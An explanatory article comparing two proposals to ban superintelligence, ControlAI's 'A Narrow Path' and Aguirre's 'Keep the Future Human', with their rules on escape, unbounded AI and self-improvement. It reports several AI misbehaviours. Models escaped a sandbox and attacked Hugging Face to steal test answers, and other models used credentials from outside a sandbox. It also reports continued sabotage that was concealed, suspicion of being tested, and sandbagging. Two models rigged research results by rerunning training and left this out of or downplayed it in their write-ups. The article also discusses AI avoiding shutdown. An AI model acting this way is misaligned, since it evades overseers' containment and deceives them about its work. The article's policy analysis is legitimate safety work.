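# Proposals to Prohibit Superintelligence: A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human

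## The two plans and why they ban some AI instead of licensing it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would far surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks. Most proposals for governing advanced AI set conditions on building it, such as safety tests, outside audits or a licence from a regulator. A smaller number would ban building superintelligence, at least until scientists know how to control it. Two of the most detailed proposals for a ban come from AI safety advocates. In October 2024, ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024). In March 2025, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published a long essay, *Keep the Future Human*. Its policy proposals are in chapter 8, *How to not build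 AGI*.

The two groups are allies more than rivals. Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, presented *A Narrow Path* in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, and Aguirre endorses the plan in a note to his own essay. Their agreement that some AI should be off limits is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

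The two plans are for different readers. A Narrow Path, which Miotti wrote with davekasten and Tolga (both forum user names), is for policymakers, and each part of it is something for governments to enact. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human begins with how a neural network learns and gets to legislation only near the end, so it suits readers new to the subject.

### Training, compute and the names for powerful AI

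The AI systems that the plans address are neural networks, each a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program scores the network's output, adjusts the weights to raise the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished network to get an answer. Both training and inference consist of arithmetic, and one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total computation, or "compute", is counted in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

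*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier version of the essay, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By 2025 Aguirre was giving 10^25 to 10^26 for leading models in general. He says matching that would take around a billion years if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping. For the original GPT-4 working at human speed, he calculates a few times 10^15 FLOP/s, because it needed about 560 trillion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) and about seven tokens a second keeps pace with human thought.

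Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute for training or for inference. More training reliably improves scores on well-defined tests. Newer models also work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when given more inference compute, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times the usual FLOP/s. A limit on training compute alone would not restrict the gains from inference.

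The terms for levels of AI ability are even less clear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) traditionally means AI at human level, but Aguirre objects that no such level exists, because people differ enormously and an AI can be far better than them at arithmetic but worse at something else. He defines "full" AGI more strictly, as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new skills. No single person can do that, though a large group of top experts might. He also takes AGI to stand for autonomous general intelligence, a system that combines high autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (the range of its tasks) and intelligence (its competence at them). When he wrote, only humans had that combination. He uses "superintelligence" for anything beyond full AGI.

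*The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign programme, sets an even higher threshold, defining superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

Both plans use licences for AI below the banned class. A licence is a regulator's permission to develop or release a system. The developer gets it by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not cause some specified harm. In *Keep the Future Human*, the requirements range from simple notification for weak systems to quantitative safety guarantees, before development starts, for the strongest systems that a regulator could still approve.

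### The treaty of 2023 and the first versions of Aguirre's essay

The idea of banning the most powerful AI and licensing a tier below it dates from 2023. In October, *Taking control* (2023) proposed that the United States and Britain, as leading AI nations, cap the compute available for AI development at home and build the means to halt dangerous development in an emergency. The first country to do this would then draft a treaty for a worldwide moratorium. A month later Miotti (2023), then at the London AI company Conjecture, published a draft of such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

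The draft sorts AI systems by the compute used to develop them. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, for both military and civilian purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could proceed if they showed they were following safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. The parties would meet every year to revise these thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms became more efficient. An international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

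By Aguirre's figure, GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, had used about twenty times the compute the treaty would allow. Read literally, the draft treaty would have made it illegal to possess GPT-4.

A separate clause of the draft bans AGI and superintelligence by name, however little compute they took. It loosely defines AGI as a system that achieves human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence as one that exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains. By these definitions, the system Aguirre calls full AGI would already count as superintelligence. The draft therefore bans systems both by compute and by capability. The later plans split these approaches, with Aguirre setting his hard limit on compute and ControlAI setting its limit on what a system can do.

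Aguirre published the first version of *Close the Gates* in November 2023, the same month as the treaty, and was still revising it in September 2024. In it he asked for an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one neural network, plus a limit on how fast the network runs. Miotti had expected such thresholds to come down over time, but Aguirre raised his training cutoff a hundredfold, from 10^25 FLOP in the earlier text to 10^27 in the 2025 essay.

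### Prohibited AI and managed AI

*Keep the Future Human* (2025) distinguishes between AI that governments must prohibit and AI that they must manage. The prohibited group includes runaway progress to superintelligence. For this group, Aguirre wants definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical verification and enforcement. The managed group includes powerful general-purpose systems, which companies already sell. Here he accepts many grey areas and relies on strong institutions to sort them out.

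A ban should be more precise than a licensing rule. A licensing regulator can handle a doubtful case by requesting more evidence, attaching a condition, or changing the rule the next year. A ban on superintelligence has to hold between rival states, because a developer can avoid a national ban by moving abroad, and no state will trust its rivals to follow a rule if nobody can measure violations. Compute is useful for such a rule because inspectors can count it, but it may not track danger closely enough. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

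AGI fits this scheme badly. Aguirre concludes his chapter on the risks by saying that "we must not build AGI", but he also thinks no existing definition would get everyone to agree on when AGI had arrived. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, would probably allow AGI strong enough to disrupt society. So he would ban superintelligence outright but rely on liability and licensing for AGI, hoping that companies whose leaders are answerable for the harm will choose not to build it until they can make it safe. In a note he adds a few other things worth forbidding, including self-replicating systems and systems designed to escape enclosure, which brings his proposal close to ControlAI's list of banned behaviours.

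### Why a licence would not be enough

In ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues write that no method exists for controlling an entity more intelligent than people. They also write that developers cannot predict how intelligent an advanced system will be before they build it, and have very limited means of measuring its competence afterwards. If that is right, licensing fails at the first step, because nobody knows how to gather the evidence that a safety case for a superintelligence would need. A regulator could refuse every application, but that would amount to a ban.

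A Narrow Path asks what would solve the problem "assuming extinction risk from AI", so a reader who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the drawbacks of its proposals.

Aguirre thinks companies and governments are racing towards AGI because each expects to hold the power that comes with it. He argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it. One reason he gives is that even an agent with a harmless aim, such as making money, has reasons to gather resources, avoid being shut down and influence the people around it, because these help with almost any aim. He compares it to a company that sets out to make a profit and ends up seeking political influence to weaken the rules that bind it. Developers can train a system to behave well, but in his view they do not know how to make it care about what people want, and it is enormously difficult to tell from outside whether it does.

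The argument also applies to an AGI that follows orders perfectly. A chief executive whose competitors use it to decide faster will have to use it too, and so will a commander whose enemy does. As its advice keeps proving good, the human's part in the decision shrinks to clicking "yes". Competition is enough to cause this, without anyone being tricked. Among states, the trouble starts before AGI exists. If one country seems close to building it, its rivals will reason that the system will either escape control and threaten everyone, or stay under control and threaten them. Either way, they have a motive to sabotage or attack the project.

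Aguirre goes further for superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than the boss, and then to widen the gap until the boss is a fern and the company is General Motors. The fern would not be in charge even if its wishes were written into the bylaws. The analogy draws on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics, the study of control systems. As Aguirre paraphrases it, a controller must have as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom.

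Aguirre writes that the conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact", which is too strong. The law requires less of a controller who needs to secure only a few outcomes, and the fern comparison is more persuasive than the theorem. He is more careful in a note, where he grants that the formal results are less thorough than pure mathematics and hopes that some quite different kind of AI might have provable safety properties. A ban should allow for that exception, and his does by letting the agency in charge raise the compute limit if it judges this safe.

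Aguirre also worries that once a company has built a system at great cost, it will be under heavy pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it, so a regulator who waits to inspect the finished model acts late. This is a stronger argument against licensing release than against licensing development, and Aguirre's own top tier requires guarantees before development begins. The case for banning superintelligence instead of licensing it therefore depends mainly on the claim that nobody could honestly give such guarantees today.

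Both plans also depend on the idea that a ban can end. Aguirre argues that humanity can decide to build superintelligence later, under better control, and that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a rushed mistake may be permanent. The exceptions are people who would die waiting for cures, which he admits would probably come more slowly in the meantime.

### The three phases of A Narrow Path

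Miotti and colleagues want countries to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years by coordinating with each other, without one power imposing the rules on the rest. Phase 0 of their plan, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that they want countries to put in place immediately, including bans on superintelligence and on several kinds of AI that could lead to it. They expect these measures, if carried out correctly, to stop anyone from building superintelligence for the whole 20 years.

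National laws would come under strain as soon as one government suspected another of cheating, so Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions meant to keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or secret development by states and private groups. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would use the time gained to develop a science of intelligence, with ways to measure it, and engineers would learn to build AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually have transformative AI under their control. The plan calls for a ban because this knowledge doesn't exist yet.

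Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralised than his own plan, *Keep the Future Human*. It would channel all frontier AI development through a single international body, and it relies on outright bans where he prefers graduated restrictions. He still supports it, but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

ControlAI has sought that political will one legislator at a time. *The Direct Institutional Plan* aims to get countries to adopt the measures at home and then build towards a treaty. In a pilot of less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians publicly backed the campaign, over a third of the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed. Giving public support is much easier for a politician than voting for a binding law, but by 2026 the idea of a ban had also reached the US Congress, in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

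## ControlAI's ban on superintelligent, escaping and unbounded AI

ControlAI condensed *A Narrow Path* into a short policy brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which has a general version and a British one. The brief proposes that governments turn their AI safety institutes into regulators that license the largest models. These regulators would also ban AI that improves other AI, superintelligent AI, AI that escapes its environment, and "unbounded" AI, for which nobody has made a safety case.

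Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bans have no such threshold, so a model trained with a hundredth of that compute would still be illegal if it could break out of its environment. Miotti explained in his Future of Life Institute interview that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of compute. One of his examples is the Chinchilla scaling laws, a better way to balance a model's size against its training data, which greatly improved models without extra compute.

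The penalties are weaker below the threshold. In the general version, a regulator could revoke an offender's licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it. A small developer may have no licence to revoke, in which case only deletion and prosecution would remain. ControlAI omits all three penalties from the British version, though a safety board could still order a shutdown.

ControlAI presents the bans as the "unacceptable risk thresholds" that governments promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to identify. This reading is generous because promising to identify thresholds did not commit governments to the ones ControlAI proposes.

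### AI that surpasses human intelligence

The brief bans superintelligence in one line: "AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks." A developer who built such a system by accident would still break this rule. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* instead calls for a ban on "the deliberate development of superintelligence". Prosecutors could prove deliberate development from a company's plans, budgets and public statements, and Miotti notes that some companies explicitly aim to build superintelligence. To prove a breach of the brief's rule, they would have to measure the system's intelligence.

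They would first need to know which humans to compare it with, but the brief does not define "human intelligence" or "general tasks". In the interview, Miotti describes superintelligence as "AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks", and adds that it could in many cases be smarter than all humans combined. ControlAI's campaign uses only the second, much higher standard. The brief would ban an AI that outperformed every individual scientist but not all scientists combined, even though that AI would not be superintelligence by the campaign's definition. The brief would probably also ban Aguirre's "full" AGI, which he would leave to licensing and liability.

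Nobody can yet measure an AI system's intelligence, either. Miotti says people can rank a rock, a flower and a mouse by intelligence, but nobody can say whether an AI system is at the level of a cat or a dog. He compares this to the study of heat before scientists had a clear measure of temperature. He thinks intelligence is as measurable as temperature, because he defines it as the ability to accomplish goals, but the science to measure it would take years to develop.

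Until then, ControlAI would have a safety board set the thresholds, with advice from a group of scientists. In practice, the evidence of a breach would be a score on tests the board chose. That could work, but what the ban meant would depend on those tests. If they were narrow, a developer could legally build a system that was superhuman at everything else. The board could also outlaw products already on sale by setting a threshold too low.

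### AI that can break out of its environment

Miotti states the rule on escape as "no AIs that can break out of their environment". He explains that escape needs its own ban because a system that can leave its environment can get around whatever limits a developer or regulator puts on it, just as a prisoner who can open the cell door makes the cell useless.

In the general version of the brief, AI systems "must not be able to escape their designated environments". They also must not be able to reach outside systems or networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers the amount of access "unsafe by design". In the British version, ControlAI changed the opening words to "must not escape", which covers the act of escaping rather than the ability. In *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), written for an American audience, ControlAI returned to ability and proposed prohibiting the "development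 and/or deployment" of dangerous capabilities such as breakout.

The two wordings require different evidence. Under the British wording, a regulator would need evidence that a model had escaped, such as logs of it connecting to a computer it was not authorized to use. Under the general wording, a test showing that the model could escape would be enough, even if it had never done so in ordinary use. Neither version mentions attempts. A model that tried to escape and failed would not break the British rule, and might not break the general one either, since the failure would be some evidence that it could not escape.

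Miotti's explanation is closer to the ability reading, but it allows a company to fix the model. He says a company must not intentionally develop escaping models and must be able to show that it isn't doing so. If it discovers that a model can escape, it should remove or constrain that ability. If it can do neither, the model should not exist. He also wants companies to build environments that make escape impossible. Whether a model is "able to escape" therefore depends on its environment as well as on the model, and a developer could comply by making the environment more secure.

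The escape ban also depends on what counts as the AI's environment. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the idea of keeping AI in a box "rather quaint", because AI companies now make every effort to connect their systems to the internet. If a company designates the whole internet as a model's environment, there is little left for the model to escape from. ControlAI's wording about access "even with authorisation" closes this loophole by letting the regulator forbid a connection that the company had approved, but it also means that the regulator could ban almost any AI agent that works online. The same page points out that a superintelligence that never left its box could still influence the world through the inventions people asked it for, which the escape ban doesn't cover.

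In the 2024 interview, Miotti gave a small example of escape. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model, given a broken security exercise, gained control of part of the surrounding test system and solved the exercise from there. The model crossed one boundary but never left the server. People disputed whether this counted as breaking out, and Miotti took the dispute as a reason to have outside inspectors decide such cases under clear rules.

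### The containment cases of 2026

A larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts much of the world's open-source AI. Blaine Dillingham, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in *Control Failure* that nobody had directed the models to do this and that escape was not their aim. They were taking a hacking test, inferred that the answers were probably on Hugging Face, and worked out that stealing them was more efficient than solving the test. OpenAI, quoted in GeekWire, explained that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". A British MP, writing in PoliticsHome, called it the first known case of an AI system autonomously hacking another company.

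Both versions of the brief would cover this case, because the models could escape and did. A rule against *trying* to escape might not have covered it, since escape was only a step towards a test score. *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Infosecurity Magazine) discusses an incident at Anthropic in which the model believed it was inside an isolated environment. ControlAI was right to leave intention out of the rule, because a model with that belief can cross a boundary without trying to.

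The second OpenAI case was milder. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Because the brief also covers access to outside networks, limited access could be a breach even without an escape, if the regulator judged it unsafe. OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when to resume. Under ControlAI's plan, before resuming it would have had to satisfy a regulator that it had removed or contained the ability, which might have taken more than eleven days.

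The hardest case for the ban comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude models in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that had been deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

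The drop from 39% to 3.1% is a big improvement in behaviour but much weaker evidence of a change in ability, because a model may be able to escape and not do so. If the ban covers ability, and a weakened sandbox counts as an environment, all three models fail and Anthropic gets no credit for the drop. If the ban covers only real escapes, none of these results is a breach, since the testers deliberately weakened the sandbox. The tests come closest to measuring how often a model will try to escape, which neither version of the brief mentions.

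A regulator would probably have to treat such results as a warning that more containment is needed. Punishing developers for them would be a mistake, because a company that could lose its model over a bad result in its own weakened sandbox would have good reason to stop running the test. A ban on the ability to escape any environment, however weak, would also outlaw every model that was good at finding software flaws. ControlAI might accept that, since hacking is one of the precursors to superintelligence it wants to prohibit, but people also use that skill to repair software.

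### Unbounded AI

Miotti admits the name "unbounded" is a little arcane, and he explains it by comparing AI to bridges. Before anyone builds a bridge, engineers calculate how many cars it can carry and how it might fail. AI developers, he says, don't know what a model can do even when training ends, and they sometimes still discover new abilities a year later. An AI system is bounded if its developer can say before deployment what it will and won't be able to do.

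Some systems pass easily. A network that looks for cancer in medical images and has no means of running code will not hack anything. Miotti also counts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as bounded. Its developers can be very confident that it will work only on proteins. When the interviewer suggested that "unbounded" might simply mean "general", Miotti disagreed, because he thinks developers could in principle bound a general system. He conceded that nobody had done it.

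Under ControlAI's proposal, developers would have to rule out only "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than predict everything an AI might do. In the general version of the brief, systems with "no safety cases" should not be "developed or deployed". ControlAI describes a safety case as a robust argument for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". In the British version, the ban applies where a robust safety case "cannot be made". Read literally, the British version is weaker, because a developer who hadn't written a safety case would break the general rule but could answer the British one by saying that someone might write one later.

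The word "use" also distinguishes this ban from the one on escape. A developer could admit that a model was able to escape, yet satisfy the ban on unbounded AI by arguing convincingly that it never would. The model would still violate the general version's ban on systems *able* to escape.

A breach of the unbounded-AI ban is much easier to prove than a breach of the other two, because the regulator only has to find that the developer's safety case is missing or inadequate. It doesn't have to show that a model is superintelligent or catch it escaping. This makes the ban the most practical of the three. It is also the broadest, because it covers systems that may be harmless but that nobody can show to be harmless.

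### Measuring a capability before the model exists

A law against building something works best when builders can tell in advance whether they are about to build it, but AI developers often can't. Miotti points out that developers can't use scaling laws, the observed patterns in how performance improves with compute and data, to predict which abilities will appear or how strong they will be. Ten times the compute will give a more powerful model, but nobody can calculate beforehand how well it will write code compared with humans or when it will become persuasive.

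A developer could therefore start a lawful training run and finish with an illegal model. By the time a test revealed this, the model would already exist and could be stolen, a risk that worried Aguirre. The test might also come too early, leading a regulator to approve an illegal model in good faith. In *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, the Centre for Future Generations warns that dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a system is operating in the real world.

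Test results also depend on how the testers set up the test. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, discusses the British government's tests of an earlier Anthropic model. The model did not go rogue when given an ordinary research task, but when the testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors and frequently tried to hide that it was doing so. Both results are accurate, but a regulator who had seen only the first would have formed the wrong impression.

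Models now also often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than Anthropic's other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. These findings don't prove that suspicion made the model behave better. But the 3.1% result in the weakened sandbox comes from the same model, so it may understate what the model would do when it thought nobody was checking.

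Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Gideon Daniel Giftson T raised this problem in June 2025 in an entry for a hackathon on finding faults in ControlAI's plan. The entry was a small project, and its summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, gives little argument for its broader complaint that the plan's policies on AI capabilities "lack technical soundness". But the objection about sandbagging has become more serious since then, because a model has to recognise a test before it can sandbag.

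### Whether a developer could prove it first

ControlAI responds to this uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on developers. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it wants companies to demonstrate that an AI "will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it". If nobody can measure a capability in advance, the company can't demonstrate this and would not be allowed to run the AI. On this view, uncertainty about an AI's capabilities is a reason for the ban, just as uncertainty about a bridge's strength is a reason not to open it.

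The reply works logically, but only if the proof comes early enough, and ControlAI is inconsistent about when it is due. In the brief, an AI without a safety case should not even be "developed". In the campaign plan, the deadline is before the company runs the AI. In the interview, Miotti says "before deployment", which is too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and OpenAI's pause in September followed an incident with a research model. A safety case due only at release would have prevented neither the attack nor the incident. To answer the objection properly, ControlAI needs the deadline to be before training, when there is no model to test and the developer has the least evidence.

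Miotti leaves it to companies to find the evidence, but suggests a few kinds he would accept. A developer could show that a model can't help with chemical weapons because it saw no chemistry in training and didn't work it out from other material. This might work for some dangers, but it won't work for escape, because breaking out of a computer system takes much the same skills as programming and operating one, which customers want from an AI agent. He would also accept a technique for reading a network's internal workings thoroughly enough to rule out a behaviour, which researchers want but don't have.

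Containment is the more promising route, since a weak model cannot escape strong enough containment even if it tries. After its pause, OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training, set its strongest models to test the containment continually, and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced safety cases of its own. Continual attacks by capable models provide good evidence of how well containment works, much better than the developer's confidence in it. But this evidence applies only to the containment tested, so the safety case would need new evidence once OpenAI sold the model to customers who connected it to their email and internal networks.

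This problem stems from the definition of a safety case. Under the British defence ministry's definition, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2025), a safety case is an argument that must establish that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A general-purpose agent has no single application, and its environment changes with every customer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports the method but acknowledges that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Developers have gained experience since then, but the containment failures of 2026 and the findings on test awareness suggest that the models have improved faster than the methods for assuring their safety.

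Current methods could therefore meet ControlAI's burden of proof for narrow systems, and perhaps for weaker general systems in a closed environment, but not for the strongest general agents, at least on escape. If a regulator interpreted "robust" strictly, the ban on unbounded AI would prohibit those agents long before anyone had to decide whether they were superintelligent.

Miotti, by contrast, says that the plan leaves other AI development free to continue, and he expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence. Narrow, bounded systems seem unlikely to be able to do that much of the world's work. A regulator who wanted the automation would have to accept safety cases that fell short of proof, and so weigh evidence and risk case by case, as a licensing authority does.

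## The ban on AI that improves AI

ControlAI's fourth ban would forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. A runaway version of this process is called an intelligence explosion. The ban is meant to give regulators time to weigh safety cases, since AI might otherwise start improving too quickly.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The process starts with a model that is good at AI research. The company that owns it runs many copies to write code, suggest experiments and analyse results, so the company finishes its next model sooner. That model is better at research and takes over the work, so the company finishes the one after it even sooner.

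Suppose the first new model takes 12 months to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The next ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole endless series fits into two years. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty had its parties revise their thresholds once a year. On this schedule, they would find one new model at their first meeting and, in theory, all the others at their second. No real company could keep up this pace, because running experiments and making chips take time. But if each model saves only a tenth of the time, the same series takes ten years. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much each model speeds up work on the next.

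Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, written after the AI evaluator METR had studied progress at Anthropic, divides the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because AI researchers still need computers to run their experiments. Research has roughly doubled in speed without being limited by a shortage of computing power, which he takes to rule out the strongest versions of the argument that such a shortage will limit progress. A shortage could still slow research later, and some algorithms may show their benefits only in very large training runs. He concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that an intelligence explosion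 is still "far from inevitable".

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that the AI would cooperate, because an AI capable of improving itself would have much the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, including its own successors. This is a good argument against assuming that an AI would choose to self-improve on its own initiative. It has less force when a company orders a model to help build the next one, as companies already do. The model's reluctance would then matter only if it refused or sabotaged the work, and sabotage would be a serious problem in itself.

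Both plans treat self-improvement as a route to superintelligence. Miotti said in his Future of Life Institute interview that ControlAI has a red line on self-improvement because it also wants one on the precursors to superintelligence. Aguirre's main target for prohibition in *Keep the Future Human* is "runaway to superintelligence". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing governments into one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Lawmakers could fall badly behind even if the feedback from AI improving AI later weakened and no explosion followed.

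### What the two plans forbid

ControlAI's brief for legislators says that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and adds "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" only adds emphasis, so the rule covers every kind of AI. Elsewhere, the brief describes the banned capability much more narrowly, as "autonomous self-improvement". Engineers who used one model to help build another would break the broad rule but not the narrow one.

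*A Narrow Path* uses the term "found system" to limit the rule. A found system is an AI system produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. ChatGPT is a found system because people wrote the program that trained its neural network, but that program found the weights. A chess program that follows rules somebody typed in is not a found system.

The distinction is meant to exempt ordinary software, since AI developers depend on many programs that people wrote and understand. It is also somewhat related to the danger, because a programmer can read the code of a hand-written tool to see what it does to the model being built, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights.

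Aguirre says much less about self-improvement. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that it would be wise to forbid systems "that can autonomously self-improve", along with deliberately deceptive AI and a few other kinds. This recommendation is not among his four main provisions. He relies instead on his compute cap to prevent runaway self-improvement, although he admits that better algorithms might force governments to lower it. The recommendation should have been in the main text, because automated research could produce those algorithms faster and so weaken the cap.

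### The argument over "found systems"

When ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* online, a critic recommended dropping the rule against AIs improving AIs and keeping the plan's other three conditions. The critic thought that the rule addressed few dangers the rest of the plan did not cover, and that it would be too unpopular to enact or, if governments softened it enough to pass, too weak to be useful.

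The plan's authors asked whether the critic still thought so after reading the detailed policy. They explained that they had defined found systems so that the rule would not affect any AI or other code written by people. They thought this greatly reduced the burden, because the rule would apply to only "a very small subset of all AI activities". Another commenter replied that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system run on weights found by optimisation, so the rule was still fairly onerous.

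The commenter was right about this. The definition protects hand-written software, which few people would have expected an AI law to ban, but it doesn't protect developers who use modern AI to build more AI. That was already common in 2024, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the leading labs' code.

The critic's claim that the rule adds little is less convincing. ControlAI's other bans mostly depend on what a finished model can do, whereas a rule about research methods applies while developers are still building it. It could also give regulators time to enforce the other bans. As for unpopularity, IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That request is much weaker than supporting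 a ban, but it shows that many people in the industry would accept some restriction.

The objection that the ban is too weak is harder to answer. If the law covers only fully autonomous research, a company can comply by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposes, which will hardly slow an intelligence explosion. One commenter suggested setting the limit by a benchmark of long, practical tasks, such as running a small business. A benchmark score would be easier to write into law, but developers can measure it only after they have built the model.

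### Five cases

The definition handles hyperparameter search fairly well. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. A program can search for good settings by training many small models and keeping the settings that worked best. If people wrote the search program, it is not a found system and the rule allows it. Some search programs, however, fit a small statistical model to past results to predict which settings to try next. Mathematical optimisation produced that statistical model, so a strict reading would ban it for improving another AI. A tool for choosing settings is unlikely to lead to superintelligence, so a sensible law would exempt it.

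A model that writes training code is a much more important case. If an engineer asks a chatbot to write part of the program that will train the next model, the chatbot, a found system, is helping to develop another. ControlAI defends its definition by contrasting systems that optimisation found with code that people wrote, but the chatbot's code is neither. A lenient regulator could treat the engineer as the author if she had read and understood the code, but this becomes less believable as the amount of AI-written code grows.

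Developers also use models to produce synthetic training data, such as solved mathematics problems, for other models. The rule forbids this too, because the data improves the new model even if the model that produced it makes no decisions about the research. The rule could even apply to developers who don't intend to use such data. Much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots, so a company that trained on ordinary web pages would be using AI output to develop AI.

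Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually to give a small, cheap model some of a larger one's ability. This breaches the rule even more clearly, although the smaller model seldom surpasses the larger one. (How to count the larger model's computation under Aguirre's cap is a separate problem.) A model can also teach itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which an AI learns from its own previous mistakes. Human researchers invented SDPO and decide when to use it, but the AI is literally improving itself.

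The last case is an agent that runs AI experiments alone. It picks an idea, writes the code, trains a model, studies the result and decides what to try next. ControlAI and Aguirre fear this process, and every version of the rule covers it if the agent aims to build its own successor. Regulators would still have to exempt some tests, since the best way to learn whether an agent can do research is to have it attempt some.

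The term "found system" doesn't distinguish this agent from a chatbot that writes training code or practice problems, because both are found systems. They differ in who decides what to do next, so a usable rule would have to address that decision.

### How much AI research is automated

AI is now very good at the programming side of research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure what METR calls a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend lasted for the three and a half years that the EU's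 AI Act took, the horizon would double more than eleven times.

Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are relevant to the ban because an AI that runs a research programme has to judge which questions are worth asking.

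The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole project. As Owen and Bye describe, it asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a technique human researchers had published too recently for either model to know about. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch adjusted for the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

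Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote while working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training scored higher but still didn't match it, so carrying out an idea was also difficult, even for a model that already knew it. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

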